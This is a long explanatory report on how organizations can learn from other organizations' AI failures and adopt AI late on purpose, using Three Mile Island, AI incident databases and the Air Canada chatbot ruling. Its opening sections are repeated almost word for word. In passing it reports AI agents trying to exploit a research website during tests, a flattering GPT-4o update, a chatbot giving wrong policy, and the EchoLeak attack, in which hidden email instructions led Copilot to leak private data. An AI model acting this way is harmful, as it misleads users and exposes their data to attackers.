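# Learning from other organizations' AI failures and choosing to adopt AI late

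## What it takes to learn from another organization's failure

Vicarious learning happens when an organization changes what it does because of another organization's experience. Suppose a hospital's staff read that a diagnostic program went wrong at another hospital, find that they use the same program, and change how their doctors check the results. They learn from the failure without having to go through it themselves, and with little effort beyond noticing it.

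The same thing can happen with AI failures, and it involves developers, which build AI models or systems, and deployers, which use them in their own work or offer them to customers. Many companies do both.

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system plays a part in harm to people, property or the environment. The *About* page of the AI Incident Database, a public collection of such events, gives as examples an autonomous car that kills a pedestrian and a facial recognition system that leads to the arrest of an innocent person. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) compared the main definitions of an incident in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* and found that they disagree on whether near misses count. The database accepts "near harm" events. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD),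 whose definition is meant as a benchmark across countries, requires actual harm, as does the European Union's reporting law. This disagreement matters because people can learn as much from a near miss as from a later event that does cause harm.

Some firms plan around other organizations' failures as well as watching them. In deliberate late adoption, a firm decides to delay using a technology until earlier adopters have produced evidence that the firm has specified. A firm that simply hasn't got round to AI is late, but not deliberately, because it hasn't decided what it is waiting to find out.

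### The steps between a failure and a safer practice

For one firm's failure to make another firm safer, six things have to happen:

1. Somebody reports the failure to people who were not there.
2. Somebody in the second organization finds the report.
3. Somebody explains the failure well enough to know what would have prevented it.
4. The second organization judges the failure relevant, meaning that it accepts that the same thing could happen to it.
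5. It acts, by changing a procedure, a setting, a training course or a purchase.
6. It remembers, so that the change outlasts the people who made it.

The order of these steps can vary. An investigator may explain a failure before any outsider has heard of it, or years afterwards. But missing any one of them is enough to lose the lesson, and some are harder than they look.

Learning from another organization's failure requires, among other things, an explanation of it. Christopher Myers, who studies learning at work, describes the usual picture of vicarious learning as one-way, with a learner watching or reading about someone and copying what worked. In *Coactive Vicarious Learning*, Myers (2018) points out that this assumes the learner already knows why the other person acted as they did and which details mattered. Written records often leave that out. In the 1980s the consulting firm Bain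 built a paper library of past projects so that its consultants could learn from them without having to contact the teams that did the work. One partner complained that it "offered a picture of a cake without giving out the recipe." Myers's remedy is for the two people to work through the experience together in conversation. His theory is about individuals, though, and a firm reading about a competitor's AI failure usually can't call the people involved, as Bain's consultants at least could within their own company.

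Organizations find it hard to retain lessons even from their own failures. *Learning From Software Failures* (2025), a case study of a national space research center, found that staff handled the lessons of software failures informally and inconsistently. The lessons often stayed in one person's memory, in unrecorded conversations, or in informal mentoring, and many participants acknowledged that failures recurred. This is only one center, but it had good reason to be careful and the failures were its own, so I would expect lessons from other organizations' failures to be retained less well.

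## What it takes to learn from another organization's failure

An organization learns vicariously when it changes what it does because of another organization's experience. Suppose a hospital reads that a diagnostic program went wrong at another hospital, finds that it runs the same program, and changes how its doctors check the results. It learns from a failure the other hospital has already suffered, with little effort beyond noticing what happened.

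Organizations that make or use artificial intelligence (AI) can learn from AI failures in the same way. A developer builds an AI model or system, and a deployer uses one in its own work or offers it to customers. Many companies do both.

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system plays a part in harm to people, property or the environment. The *About* page of the AI Incident Database, a public collection of such events, gives the examples of an autonomous car that kills a pedestrian and a facial recognition system that leads to the arrest of an innocent person. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compared the main definitions of an incident and found that they differ on whether to include near misses. The database accepts "near harm" events. The Organisation for Economic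 Co-operation and Development (OECD), which intends its definition as a benchmark across countries, requires actual harm, and so does the European Union's reporting law. The choice matters for learning because a near miss can teach the same lesson as a later event that causes harm.

Some firms plan around other organizations' failures. Deliberate late adoption is a decision to delay using a technology until earlier adopters have produced evidence that the firm named in advance. A firm that simply hasn't got round to AI doesn't meet this definition, because it hasn't decided what it is waiting to find out.

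### The steps between a failure and a safer practice

For one firm's failure to make another firm safer, six things have to happen:

1. Somebody reports the failure to people who were not there.
2. Somebody in the second organization finds the report.
3. Somebody explains the failure well enough to know what would have prevented it.
4. The second organization judges the failure relevant, meaning that it accepts that the same thing could happen to it.
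5. It acts, by changing a procedure, a setting, a training course or a purchase.
6. It remembers, so that the change outlasts the people who made it.

The order of these steps can vary. An investigator may explain a failure before any outsider has heard of it, or years afterwards. But the lesson is lost if any step is missing, and some steps are harder than they look.

Learning from another organization's failure requires, among other things, an explanation of why it happened. Christopher Myers, who studies learning at work, writes in *Coactive Vicarious Learning* (2018) that vicarious learning is usually described as a one-way process in which a learner watches or reads about someone and copies what worked. He points out that this assumes the learner already knows why the other person acted as they did and which details mattered. Written records often leave that out. In the 1980s the consulting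 firm Bain built a paper library of past projects so that its consultants could learn from them without contacting the teams that did the work. One partner complained that it "offered a picture of a cake without giving out the recipe." Myers's remedy is for the two people to talk through the experience together. His theory is about individuals, and the Bain consultants could at least phone colleagues at their own company, whereas a firm reading about a competitor's AI failure usually can't phone the people involved.

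Organizations find it hard to remember the lessons of even their own failures. *Learning From Software Failures* (2025), a case study of a national space research center, found that staff there handled the lessons of software failures informally and inconsistently. The lessons often lived in one person's memory, in unrecorded conversations, or in informal mentoring, and many participants acknowledged that failures recurred. This is only one center, but it had strong reasons to be careful and the failures were its own. Lessons from another organization's failures are probably even harder to retain.

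### Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island

In March 1979 an accident severely damaged a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The same accident had nearly happened eighteen months earlier at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, whose reactor came from the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox (B&W).

In these reactors, water under high pressure carries heat away from the core. A tank called the pressurizer keeps the pressure up. A relief valve at the top of the tank opens if the pressure climbs too high and should close again when it falls. If the valve sticks open, cooling water escapes and the pressure drops. Water elsewhere in the system then starts to boil, and the steam pushes water up into the pressurizer. As a result, the pressurizer's water gauge can rise while the reactor is losing water. Operators who trust the gauge will think the system is too full and cut back the emergency pumps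 when the core needs them.

Operators at Davis-Besse made this mistake in September 1977. The valve stuck open, the level rose while the pressure fell, and they interfered with the emergency injection of water. They were lucky that nothing serious came of it. The reactor was running at only 9 percent of its power, and about 20 minutes in, someone closed a backup valve, which stopped the leak.

At Three Mile Island the valve stuck open on March 28, 1979. A light in the control room showed only that the system had sent the valve a signal to close, but the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed. The emergency pumps came on automatically. The operators worried that the pressurizer was filling up, so they cut the flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. The leak went on for more than two hours, and much of the core was uncovered for long periods. The President's Commission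 on the Accident at Three Mile Island (the Kemeny Commission) estimated that the metal casing had failed on around 90 percent of the fuel rods. It put the cost of the accident at between $1 billion and $1.86 billion if the owners could repair the plant, and more if they could not. It also concluded that the core would have escaped damage, despite the stuck valve, if the operators had left the pumps alone.

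Several people had foreseen the accident. B&W and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had both investigated the event at Davis-Besse. More than a year before the accident, a B&W engineer wrote in an internal memo that it was "quite possible, perhaps probable" that the same event at full power would have uncovered the core.

Thirteen months before the Three Mile Island accident, a senior engineer at Babcock & Wilcox (B&W) asked for clearer instructions to operators, but the request "fell between the cracks." In January 1978 an NRC official warned that operators were likely to make the mistake they later made in the accident. An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a utility, worked out the problem of the rising water level and falling pressure on his own. B&W received his report in April 1978 and took nine months to answer. Relief valves had stuck open at B&W plants nine times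 by the time of the accident, and the Kemeny Commission found that B&W had not told its customers.

People had reported the failure, at least to the manufacturer and the regulator, and several of them could explain it. But neither B&W nor the NRC told the utilities what operators should do, so Metropolitan Edison, the company that ran Three Mile Island, had no warning to find. Myers counts it as learning when people become able to respond differently, whether or not they ever do. By that measure, the engineer at B&W had learned from Davis-Besse, but the operators who controlled the pumps had not.

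A warning might not have helped much even if B&W had sent one. At Three Mile Island, analysts with no nuclear background screened the reports of other plants' experience without instructions on how to do it. Their summaries sometimes took several months to reach the right people. The reviewer in the training department was often too busy to get to them for several more months. The department held one two-hour class a year on what had happened elsewhere.

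The plant also learned poorly from its own experience. Its relief valve had stuck open about a year before the accident, and the plant responded by installing the misleading light. The problem was therefore only partly that the earlier failure had happened elsewhere.

The commission judged that B&W could have prevented the accident by heeding its senior engineer. The danger was visible before the accident, although the right memorandum is easier to pick out afterwards. A major government-commissioned study had shown in 1974 that small leaks of this kind were much more likely than the large pipe breaks on which the NRC concentrated, and that they could end just as badly. The commission concluded from that study that the industry should have expected such an accident by 1979.

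### Why waiting belongs to the same subject

A firm that delays adopting AI so that others can make the early mistakes depends on those mistakes happening and on six further steps. Someone must report the failures, and the firm must find the reports, understand them, recognize that they apply to it, do something different when it finally adopts AI, and keep doing it. If each step worked nine times out of ten, independently of the rest, all six would work only about 53 percent of the time.

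That figure is only an illustration, since real chances can't simply be multiplied. Having several routes makes a lesson more likely to get through, but the same obstacle can block them all. Before Three Mile Island, warnings came from inside B&W, from inside the NRC and from another utility, but none led to a notice to the plants.

Davis-Besse later showed how relying on others to fail first can go wrong. In March 2002, after the NRC had let the plant delay an inspection for cracked tubes in its reactor vessel, staff discovered serious corrosion from leaking coolant. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by the US Congress's audit office, called it the most serious safety issue to face the country's commercial nuclear industry since Three Mile Island. The plant's operator, FirstEnergy, investigated why its staff had missed the danger. According to Nuclear Engineering International,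 they knew that cracking would come eventually, but because the plant was relatively new, they thought they would see it elsewhere first. They also had industry information about how boric acid in the coolant could cause damage, but failed to apply it correctly. The NRC replied that FirstEnergy had treated the cracking as something that "can't happen."

Like a late adopter of AI, FirstEnergy was relying on other organizations to run into problems first, although it wasn't delaying a technology. This is riskier than it looks, because a firm that uses a well-tested system for an unusual job may be the first to encounter a particular failure, however long it has waited.

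A late adopter may also get lower prices and a better product, whether or not it has studied anyone's mistakes. But it has to learn from other organizations' errors to avoid repeating them, at least where the developer can't remove those errors for everyone.

### What developers and deployers can learn from each other

B&W could see valves sticking across all its customers' plants, while each utility mainly saw its own. AI developers and deployers similarly have different information about failures. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that both can collect full data on their own systems, whereas public databases hold only what somebody has published or volunteered. A developer may see the same fault across many customers, and it knows how it trained the model and which safeguards it added. A deployer knows what job it gave the system, what permissions the system had, whether anyone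 checked the output, and who bore the damage.

An organization may see only part of an AI incident. Sidhu and colleagues point out that the signs can be scattered among cloud providers, partner companies and the firms that build products on a model. Automated monitoring also leaves gaps. In an analysis they cite of generative AI cloud services, people rather than monitors reported 38.3 percent of incidents.

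Developers and deployers can use different lessons from a failure. A developer studying a rival's failure will look for something to change in training, testing or safeguards. A deployer can rarely change the model, so it learns more from another deployer's account of how the work was set up and from the developer's account of known faults. When a developer fixes a model, its customers can benefit without hearing about the failure that prompted the fix, but the fix doesn't improve their habits of use. At Three Mile Island, the operators could have saved the core without a better valve, but they needed someone to tell them to leave the pumps running.

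## Finding other organizations' failures and seeing what the record omits

Someone looking for reports of other organizations' failures can start with public incident databases, which draw mostly on the news, then turn to court records and what companies have published about themselves.

### The incident databases

The AI Incident Database is a good place to begin. Its newest entry in mid-November 2026 was number 1828. Anyone can submit a report through a web form, and editors review it before adding it. People who aren't sure whether an event counts are encouraged to submit it anyway. But by July 2026 the lead editor, Daniel Atherton, had contributed 902 incidents, more than half of the total.

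Each entry collects reports of one event and lists who built the system, who was using it and whom it allegedly harmed. Most of the reports are news stories, but some are notices from the organizations involved. In November 2026, for example, the city of Toyooka in Japan announced that a self-driving bus had swerved to avoid an oncoming vehicle and hit a stone wall on the first day of a passenger trial. The notice gives the time, the place and the number of passengers, none of whom were hurt. But it lists the cause as unknown, so readers will have to check later for an explanation.

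The database works best for finding particular cases. Users can search the text of the reports and sign up for notices of new incidents. But many of the reports describe people using AI to do harm, which is of limited help to a company worried about its own systems. The MIT AI Risk Initiative found that around half of the reported incidents involve systems that generate video, voices or images.

Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2026) groups the 148 incidents that the database added between May and July 2026. The largest groups were scams and impersonation, with 27 incidents, and political influence operations, with 25. A company could probably learn more from the 19 cases of errors in formal records such as court filings, policy papers and journalism, or from the 11 that involved cybersecurity or AI agents (programs that take actions on a user's behalf). In one of those 11, Meta's AI support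 bot reportedly enabled takeovers of high-profile Instagram accounts.

The same batch contains a large cluster of incidents from Kosovo. Atherton had seen reports of AI-generated videos around an election there, looked more closely at the local press, and then worked backward through its older stories. He warns that such clusters partly reflect what the editors were researching. Kosovo may have no more AI incidents than its neighbors.

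The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* is more than ten times as large. It listed about 19,565 incidents and hazards in early December 2026, up from about 16,101 in late June. A hazard is something that could plausibly lead to harm but hasn't yet. Software scans the news, groups articles about the same event and writes a summary. It also labels the industry, the people affected and the type of harm, and gives a reason for classing the event as an incident or a hazard.

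That second category includes many things that nobody would call a failure. The entries for December 2, 2026 include Elon Musk's warning that AI could wipe out humanity and the Greek prime minister's advice to students about deepfakes, which are realistic fake videos, images or recordings. Even some of the incidents are disputes about how a developer built its product, such as a Dutch company's lawsuit over the data that OpenAI used for training. The monitor's total is therefore not a count of failures, but the monitor is useful because it is fast and includes countries that the English-language press covers thinly.

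A third collection is the AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies (AIAAIC) repository. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) reports that it held hundreds of incidents in early 2025, mostly from the general and trade press. Members of the public submit cases, editors review them, and the data are free. Richards and colleagues thought its core data were similar to those of the AI Incident Database but less well structured for analysis. A searcher would therefore use it mainly to find cases that the first database missed, including controversies in which the harm is still disputed.

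According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*, the MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to sort 1,600 incidents from the AI Incident Database by risk, cause and severity. The tracker collects no incidents of its own, so a case that appears in both places has only one source. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy* has 13 types of harm, each with five levels from negligible to catastrophic. A 2025 update to the AI Incident Tracker added a diagram of possible causes for each incident and a note of anything ambiguous in the reports.

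These labels help a searcher narrow a long list. The suggested causes may also prompt good questions, but the model's only sources are the reports everyone else can read, so it can't supply facts the journalists never had.

The severity ratings also need some caution. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) reports that two experts independently rated ten incidents. Their agreement on severity scored only 0.31, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. With revised instructions, the best language model matched the experts' final verdicts at least as well as the experts had matched each other. This is weak evidence that the model rates severity reliably, because the experts' own agreement was low and the researchers had revised the instructions using the same ten incidents.

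### Court records and companies' own accounts

No single register covers court cases about AI failures, so a searcher has to look for them by company, product or type of mistake. The AI Incident Database lists many of the better-known cases, and the searcher can then look up their filings and rulings.

Court records document fabricated legal citations especially well, because the faulty document is itself part of the record and a judge has often ruled on it. In *Lexos Media v. Overstock*, for example, the court identified AI-generated citations and sanctioned the lawyers. The cases also extend beyond careless users of general chatbots. Atherton's list includes one case in which Westlaw CoCounsel, a product made for legal research, reportedly produced false quotations, and another in which the large law firm Sullivan & Cromwell reportedly filed an emergency motion with AI-generated errors.

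Other kinds of lawsuit are harder to learn from. A complaint gives one side's allegations, and a settlement can end the case before a court decides whether they are true. Cases also reach court only when someone has a legal claim and thinks it is worth the expense.

The organization that had the failure usually knows the most about it, and a few organizations publish what they learned. In November 2026 the research organization Epoch AI described how AI agents had tried to exploit weaknesses in its website during tests by another company, Trajectory Labs. Epoch did not name the models because it had not independently verified which ones were involved. That was fair to the developers, but other users of those models can't tell that the warning applies to them.

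Such accounts are rare, and McGregor (2026), the founder of the AI Incident Database, thinks the law is a large part of the reason. He points out in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* that a company may have to hand its written record of harm to the other side in a lawsuit. He cites a March 2026 trial in which a jury found Meta and Google liable over social media addiction, with about two thousand similar cases awaiting the result. Many companies keep complaints, bug reports and lists of model flaws, which can serve some of the same purposes as incident records. But they mostly keep them private, and the laws that require reports to governments cover only the most serious cases.

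The private record may be far larger than the public one. In September 2026 the news site Axios reported tens of thousands of incidents involving AI agents at OpenAI and elsewhere, most of them not known to have caused harm. Marcus (2026), in *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands*, noted that a few days earlier the public had heard of only "dozens" from OpenAI. The AI Incident Database has fewer than 2,000 entries from all companies and countries, though the numbers aren't directly comparable because companies may define an incident more loosely than the databases do.

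### What the news can and can't teach

Richards and colleagues studied what people can learn from the AI Incident Database as it stands. They downloaded it in March 2025, when it had 962 incidents and 4,743 reports, and recorded who had built and deployed each system and who was harmed. They then read all 638 reports on the 48 incidents that editors had tagged as having a response, and compared similar incidents to see which ones drew a response and why.

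The editors introduced the response tag in 2023 to collect information missing from news coverage. They hoped developers and deployers would publicly acknowledge incidents and perhaps explain what happened, why, and what they were doing to prevent a repeat. The editors tagged 163 reports, but Richards and colleagues found that only five were official responses of this kind. The rest were reactions from other people, such as victims and lawmakers, or statements in which a company answered a journalist or regulator and often blamed somebody else.

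Even the five official responses, in which organizations promised to learn from their failures, left out the details that another developer would need. One was Microsoft's blog post about Tay, a chatbot that began posting racist and sexist messages within a day of its release.

For these reasons, Richards and colleagues accept that the database falls short of its original purpose of helping engineers avoid one another's mistakes. Its founders modeled it on aviation, but aviation has specialist investigators who can examine the wreckage and question the people involved, while most AI incidents have only press coverage. Outsiders can learn a great deal where investigators have done similar work on AI. After a self-driving car first killed a pedestrian, regulators published detailed reports, and the researcher Carl Macrae used them and other accounts to identify 24 sources of risk.

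Richards and colleagues think the database is more useful for learning how people and institutions respond to a failure. They found that having a known company to blame did not make a response more likely. The same organization had built and deployed the system in 45 percent of all incidents, but in only 33 percent of those with responses. Both the developer and the deployer were unknown in 9.4 percent of all incidents and 29 percent of those with responses. Most of these involved deepfakes. After fake nude images of students circulated at a New Jersey high school, for instance, parents organized, police investigated and lawmakers proposed new rules.

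A program for predicting sepsis made many more errors at one hospital than its developer had advertised. The developer's spokesperson replied that customers could adjust the program to suit their own practice, but didn't explain how to do so properly. Other hospitals can still learn from the reply that the developer may consider the settings the customer's responsibility, which is worth establishing before signing a contract.

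The patterns are suggestive at best, since they come from 48 incidents that a small group of editors happened to tag. Richards and colleagues say these incidents don't represent AI failures in general.

### Failures without the number of users

A single well-documented case is enough to show that something can go wrong, but not how often. To estimate the failure rate, a searcher also needs to know how many organizations use the system and what share of failures gets reported.

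Suppose a firm is thinking of buying an AI system to process invoices and finds reports of 12 failures at other companies that use it. If only 5 percent of failures are ever reported, the true number is 12 ÷ 0.05 = 240. Assuming no company has had more than one failure, 24 percent of companies using the system have had one if there are 1,000 of them, and 2.4 percent if there are 10,000.

The firm might buy the system in the second case and not in the first, but the 12 reports would be the same in both. The failure rate also depends on the guess about reporting. If companies report 20 percent of failures instead of 5 percent, the estimated number of failures falls to 60, and the rates fall to 6 percent and 0.6 percent. So the same reports could fit a failure rate of 24 percent or one forty times lower.

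News stories about AI incidents usually leave out both numbers. Booth (2026) reported in TIME, using the AI Incident Database, that incidents rose by 50 percent a year from 2022 to 2024. AI use also grew over that period, so the risk per use could have risen, fallen or stayed the same. The OECD points out that incidents have been falling as a share of all AI news, but this compares them with how much the press writes about AI rather than how much people use it.

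Public health agencies have long had a similar problem, because they must respond to outbreaks before they have complete figures. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, propose handling AI incidents in the same way. They would place each type of incident in one of six phases:

1. There are no known cases.
2. Cases are rare.
3. Cases are growing faster than use of the technology, and nobody has them under control.
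4. Cases are common and persistent, and efforts to reduce them haven't worked.
5. Cases continue, but at a lower rate and with less severe harm.
6. Cases are rare and mild because the controls are working.

A government might monitor incidents in the early phases and require audits or incident reports in the later ones. To judge which phase applies, analysts would correct incident counts for late reports, divide them by some measure of use, and allow for bursts of media attention.

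Abraham and colleagues tested this on self-driving cars in California, one of the few places with good figures for both failures and use. Companies that test the cars on public roads there must report every collision within ten days and their mileage each year. If news coverage were a good guide, the monthly count of incidents in the AI Incident Database would rise and fall with the official count of collisions.

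The database's figures correlated only weakly with the official collision records, at 0.123, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Allowing for delays in news coverage raised the correlation only to 0.199, which was not statistically significant. When the researchers used each set of figures to assign a phase to every month, the two agreed 15.3 percent of the time, against 9.7 percent by chance. The database had no incidents in more than half of the months, although the official records had at least one collision in every month.

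This is strong evidence against using news counts to track risk, at least for self-driving cars, which get more press attention than most business software. In the official figures, incidents per mile appeared to fall between late 2020 and late 2024, but the trend was weak enough to be due to chance.

Abraham and colleagues conclude that experts should decide the phase, using the counts as one piece of evidence. To demonstrate this, they read the California reports and identified when the companies Waymo and Cruise began driving there and when Cruise stopped. Their approach seems sensible, but the demonstration doesn't test it well because they already had the official figures. A fairer test would give the news reports to experts who hadn't seen those figures.

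They also tried the method on deepfakes, for which nobody has official figures. They estimated use by counting the programmers who had bookmarked the leading deepfake tools on GitHub, a site for sharing code. After this adjustment, the risk appeared to jump in March 2022, about a year before the raw counts surged, and it stayed high for the next 43 months. The finding held when they varied their assumptions, but bookmarks are a poor measure of use, and one person with one tool can make thousands of fakes.

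Better figures would require somebody to count AI systems before they fail. Carnegie Mellon University's *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice* (2026) suggests keeping a database of AI systems for this kind of early warning. Until one exists, a firm can ask the vendor how many customers use the product and how long they have used it. This matters most to a firm waiting for a technology to become safer, because a drop in reported failures could mean that the product has improved, that fewer people are using it, or that journalists have lost interest.

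### Successes without the failures

Published case studies, by contrast, usually describe projects that worked, often because the vendor or the customer wanted to advertise them, and leave out similar projects that failed.

Managers learn by looking at other companies, but companies that fail tend to close or drop out of sight, so managers mostly study the survivors. In *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management* (2003), the management scholar Jerker Denrell showed that this makes risky practices look better than they are.

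He considers a practice that makes both very good and very bad results more likely but doesn't improve the average. Of the many companies that try it, some do extremely well and others do so badly that they go out of business. Anyone who surveys the companies still operating will find that those using the practice do better than the rest, because its worst results have disappeared from the sample. A manager who copies it will be taking on a risk that the survey couldn't show.

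The manager needs to study the companies that tried the practice and failed, but these are the hardest to find. Studying more survivors only makes the manager more confident in the same wrong answer.

AI projects fit this pattern well. Suppose several retailers hand all their customer service to a chatbot. One saves a lot of money and appears in the vendor's brochure. Another loses customers, rehires its staff, and has little reason to tell anyone. A retailer that reads the brochure will learn how to copy the first but not how likely it is to end up like the second.

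Some case studies may describe even the successes inaccurately. Atherton's list for mid-2026 includes a KPMG report that allegedly contained invented citations and inaccurate case studies of AI agents.

Incident databases are biased toward bad news and case studies toward good news. Nobody knows how large either bias is, so there is no reason to assume that the truth lies halfway between them.

Some failures appear in neither place. If a company spends a year on an AI assistant that its staff then refuse to use, it has wasted money but may not have harmed anyone, so the failure would probably not appear in an incident database. The company is also unlikely to write a case study about it. To find these failures, a buyer can ask the vendor to name customers who stopped using the product, as well as satisfied ones. The vendor may refuse, but its old press releases often name customers, and the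 buyer can ask those customers whether they still use the product.

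## Working out the cause and whether it applies to you

To decide whether to act on a report of another organization's AI failure, a firm has to establish what happened, look for the causes, and check whether it uses AI for something similar. If it does, it then has to choose a safeguard and test it.

The Air Canada chatbot case is good to practice on because it is short and public, and many people have misdescribed it. A home insurer, for example, might be planning an AI assistant to answer customers' questions about their cover and how to claim. Someone on the project has read that a tribunal held an airline responsible for its chatbot's bad advice, and wants to know whether the same could happen to the insurer.

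### Separating what is known from what people have guessed

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book flights between Vancouver and Toronto. Moffatt asked the site's chatbot about bereavement fares, which are discounts for people traveling after a death in the family. According to its answer, customers who had already traveled could apply for the discount within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in the answer linked to a page that ruled out requests made after travel. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied for the discount within a week, but Air Canada refused to pay.

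In February 2023 Moffatt sent the airline a screenshot of the answer. An employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. These facts come from *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims ruling in which British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars in damages, interest and fees.

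Nobody has publicly established why the chatbot gave the wrong answer. Air Canada didn't tell the tribunal how the chatbot worked. *Proving AI's misrepresentations*, an article in the Canadian Bar Association's National Magazine, reports that a spokesperson later said the airline had developed it before generative AI became available. Ashley Belanger of Ars Technica reported in February 2024 that the airline's chief information officer had earlier called the chatbot an AI "experiment." Both statements could be true, since people also use "AI" for older programs that don't generate their own text.

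*A Word of Caution*, a note by the law firm McMillan, suggests that the chatbot may have picked prewritten replies by keyword, and that one of them may have been out of date. There is some evidence that a reply was out of date. CTV News' *What do Canadian airlines offer in terms of bereavement fares* describes an earlier Air Canada policy that allowed refunds after travel if the passenger applied within 90 days of the death. JB0591 (2017) thanked the airline in *Bereavement Fare*, a post on a travelers' forum, for applying its policy after a trip.

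But the match isn't exact. The old refunds covered international flights, whereas Moffatt flew within Canada, and the old 90-day period started at the death rather than when the ticket was issued. The chatbot may have repeated another version of the policy, garbled the old one or made up a new one. An outdated reply seems the most likely explanation to me, but that is a guess.

Many accounts state an unproven cause as fact. The OECD's *Air Canada Ordered to Compensate Passenger Misled by Chatbot's Incorrect Fare Advice* (2024), a software-written entry in its incident monitor, gives the AI system's "malfunction" as the cause. *Courts to Companies*, from the trade publication PYMNTS, still called the policy "fabricated" in July 2026. Such accounts describe a ruling that contains no evidence about the cause, so they don't confirm one another, though the insurer's team might think they do.

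The team can avoid this by writing down each statement with its source and marking it as known or inferred. Sidhu and colleagues describe a classification scheme for AI incidents that requires whoever labels the technical cause to mark it as "known" or "potential." For Air Canada, the wrong answer and the correct page are known, but every explanation of the wrong answer is only potential.

### Looking for causes

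A root cause is a condition that was necessary for the failure and that somebody can change to prevent a repeat. A failure can have several root causes. The death of Moffatt's grandmother was necessary for this failure, but it isn't a root cause because an airline can't prevent it.

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan sort possible causes into three groups in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*. They designed the framework for agents, but much of it works for a chatbot too.

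System factors are part of the product wherever people use it. They include the training data, the training methods, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and the scaffolding (the ordinary code that connects a model to its users and to other programs). Even the developer can find it hard to identify which of these caused a failure. In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o excessively flattering, and OpenAI could say only that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, may have combined to cause the problem.

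Contextual factors are the task, tools and information available in a particular use. For example, a support assistant that usually looks up a customer's past orders might give generic advice when it reaches a limit on lookups. Outdated documents are another contextual factor.

Cognitive errors are mistakes in noticing information, understanding it, choosing what to do or doing it. For example, a coding assistant asked to add subscription payments might leave out the code that bills customers each month because it misunderstood what a subscription involves. Ezell and colleagues use the term for visible behavior and don't assume that AI systems think as people do.

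Each group calls for different records:

| Type of cause | Records that help to identify it | What it might have been at Air Canada |
|---|---|---|
| System factor | System prompts, scaffolding logs, system documents and logs of changes | An old reply written into the chatbot |
| Contextual factor | Users' messages, documents the system consulted, details of its tools | An old policy document that the chatbot looked up |
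| Cognitive error | The model's written reasoning, its responses and its actions | A misreading of the correct policy, or an invented rule |

The model's reasoning, responses and actions, along with timestamps and similar details, can also help with the other two groups. Written reasoning calls for some caution because it isn't always a faithful account of how the model reached its answer.

The groups overlap. For example, an outdated policy could be a system factor or a contextual one, depending on where the chatbot stored it. Ezell and colleagues recommend using whichever label best helps the investigator find a fix.

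Outsiders rarely have these records. Ezell and colleagues give the example of EchoLeak, a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker extract private data by sending an email with hidden instructions. They could tell from public information that the safeguards had failed to catch the instructions, but not whether the model had mistaken them for a genuine request or had recognized them as malicious and obeyed anyway. They would need the logs and the model's reasoning to find out, and to judge whether Microsoft's fix was adequate.

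The company may no longer have the records either. Anthropic, for instance, kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default in 2025. Moffatt sent the screenshot 86 days after the conversation, so a company with a 30-day limit could have deleted its copy by then. The insurer should keep its assistant's logs for at least as long as customers have to dispute a claim.

Fault-tree analysis, an older method from engineering, starts with the harm and works backward. The analyst writes down the events that could produce it and joins them with "and" where all of them are necessary, or "or" where any one is enough. A simple tree for the Air Canada case has two lines:

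- **Customer loses money** = wrong answer AND customer relies on it AND airline refuses to honor it
- **Wrong answer** = outdated text OR misread text OR invented text

A minimal cut set is a combination of events that together cause the harm, but would not if any one were missing. This tree has three, each combining one possible source of the wrong answer with the customer's reliance on it and the airline's refusal to honor it. If Air Canada had honored the answer, Moffatt would have lost nothing, whatever the source of the error. That would have cost the airline little, since the damages were only $650.88. The insurer can't rely on this remedy as comfortably, because honoring a wrong answer about flood cover could cost it the price of a house.

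The tree shows how conditions combine and where a safeguard could interrupt them. The framework complements it by helping the team think of causes to put in the tree and decide which records to ask for. But neither can identify the actual cause without evidence. Caltais, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga (2026), in *Actual causality in fault trees*, distinguish between what can go wrong and why something has gone wrong. To address the second question, they combine fault trees with a formal theory of causation from Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl. Roughly, an analyst applying the theory asks whether the outcome would have been different if a condition had been different, sometimes with other facts held fixed. The analyst must know which events actually occurred, and nobody outside Air Canada knows that for the chatbot's wrong answer.

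Language models can quickly suggest causes, as Mylius demonstrated in *Root cause analysis of AI safety incidents* by having them read incident reports and infer what might have gone wrong. The insurer could use one to find branches its team had missed, but it would still have to mark them all as potential.

Some engineers prefer the "five whys," in which they keep asking why until they reach something they can fix. A post on the software blog tianpan.co (2026) argues that this doesn't work for AI failures because it assumes a single traceable cause, and uses Air Canada as an example. That may be right about a generative model. But if the chatbot was using an old script, the method would work well. Engineers would find that the answer was wrong because the script was old, and that the script was old because nobody changed it when the policy changed. They would then ask whose job it was to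 change it.

### Matching an incident to the firm's own uses

Searching by vendor or model is a poor way for the insurer to find relevant incidents. *Matching Incidents to Use Cases* (Kornilova, McGregor and Atherton, 2026), a post on the AI Incident Database's blog, explains that a popular model accumulates incidents from many unrelated uses, and that the most instructive case may involve a different model. The search would also miss the Air Canada incident, because the database identifies the product only as "Air Canada website chatbot."

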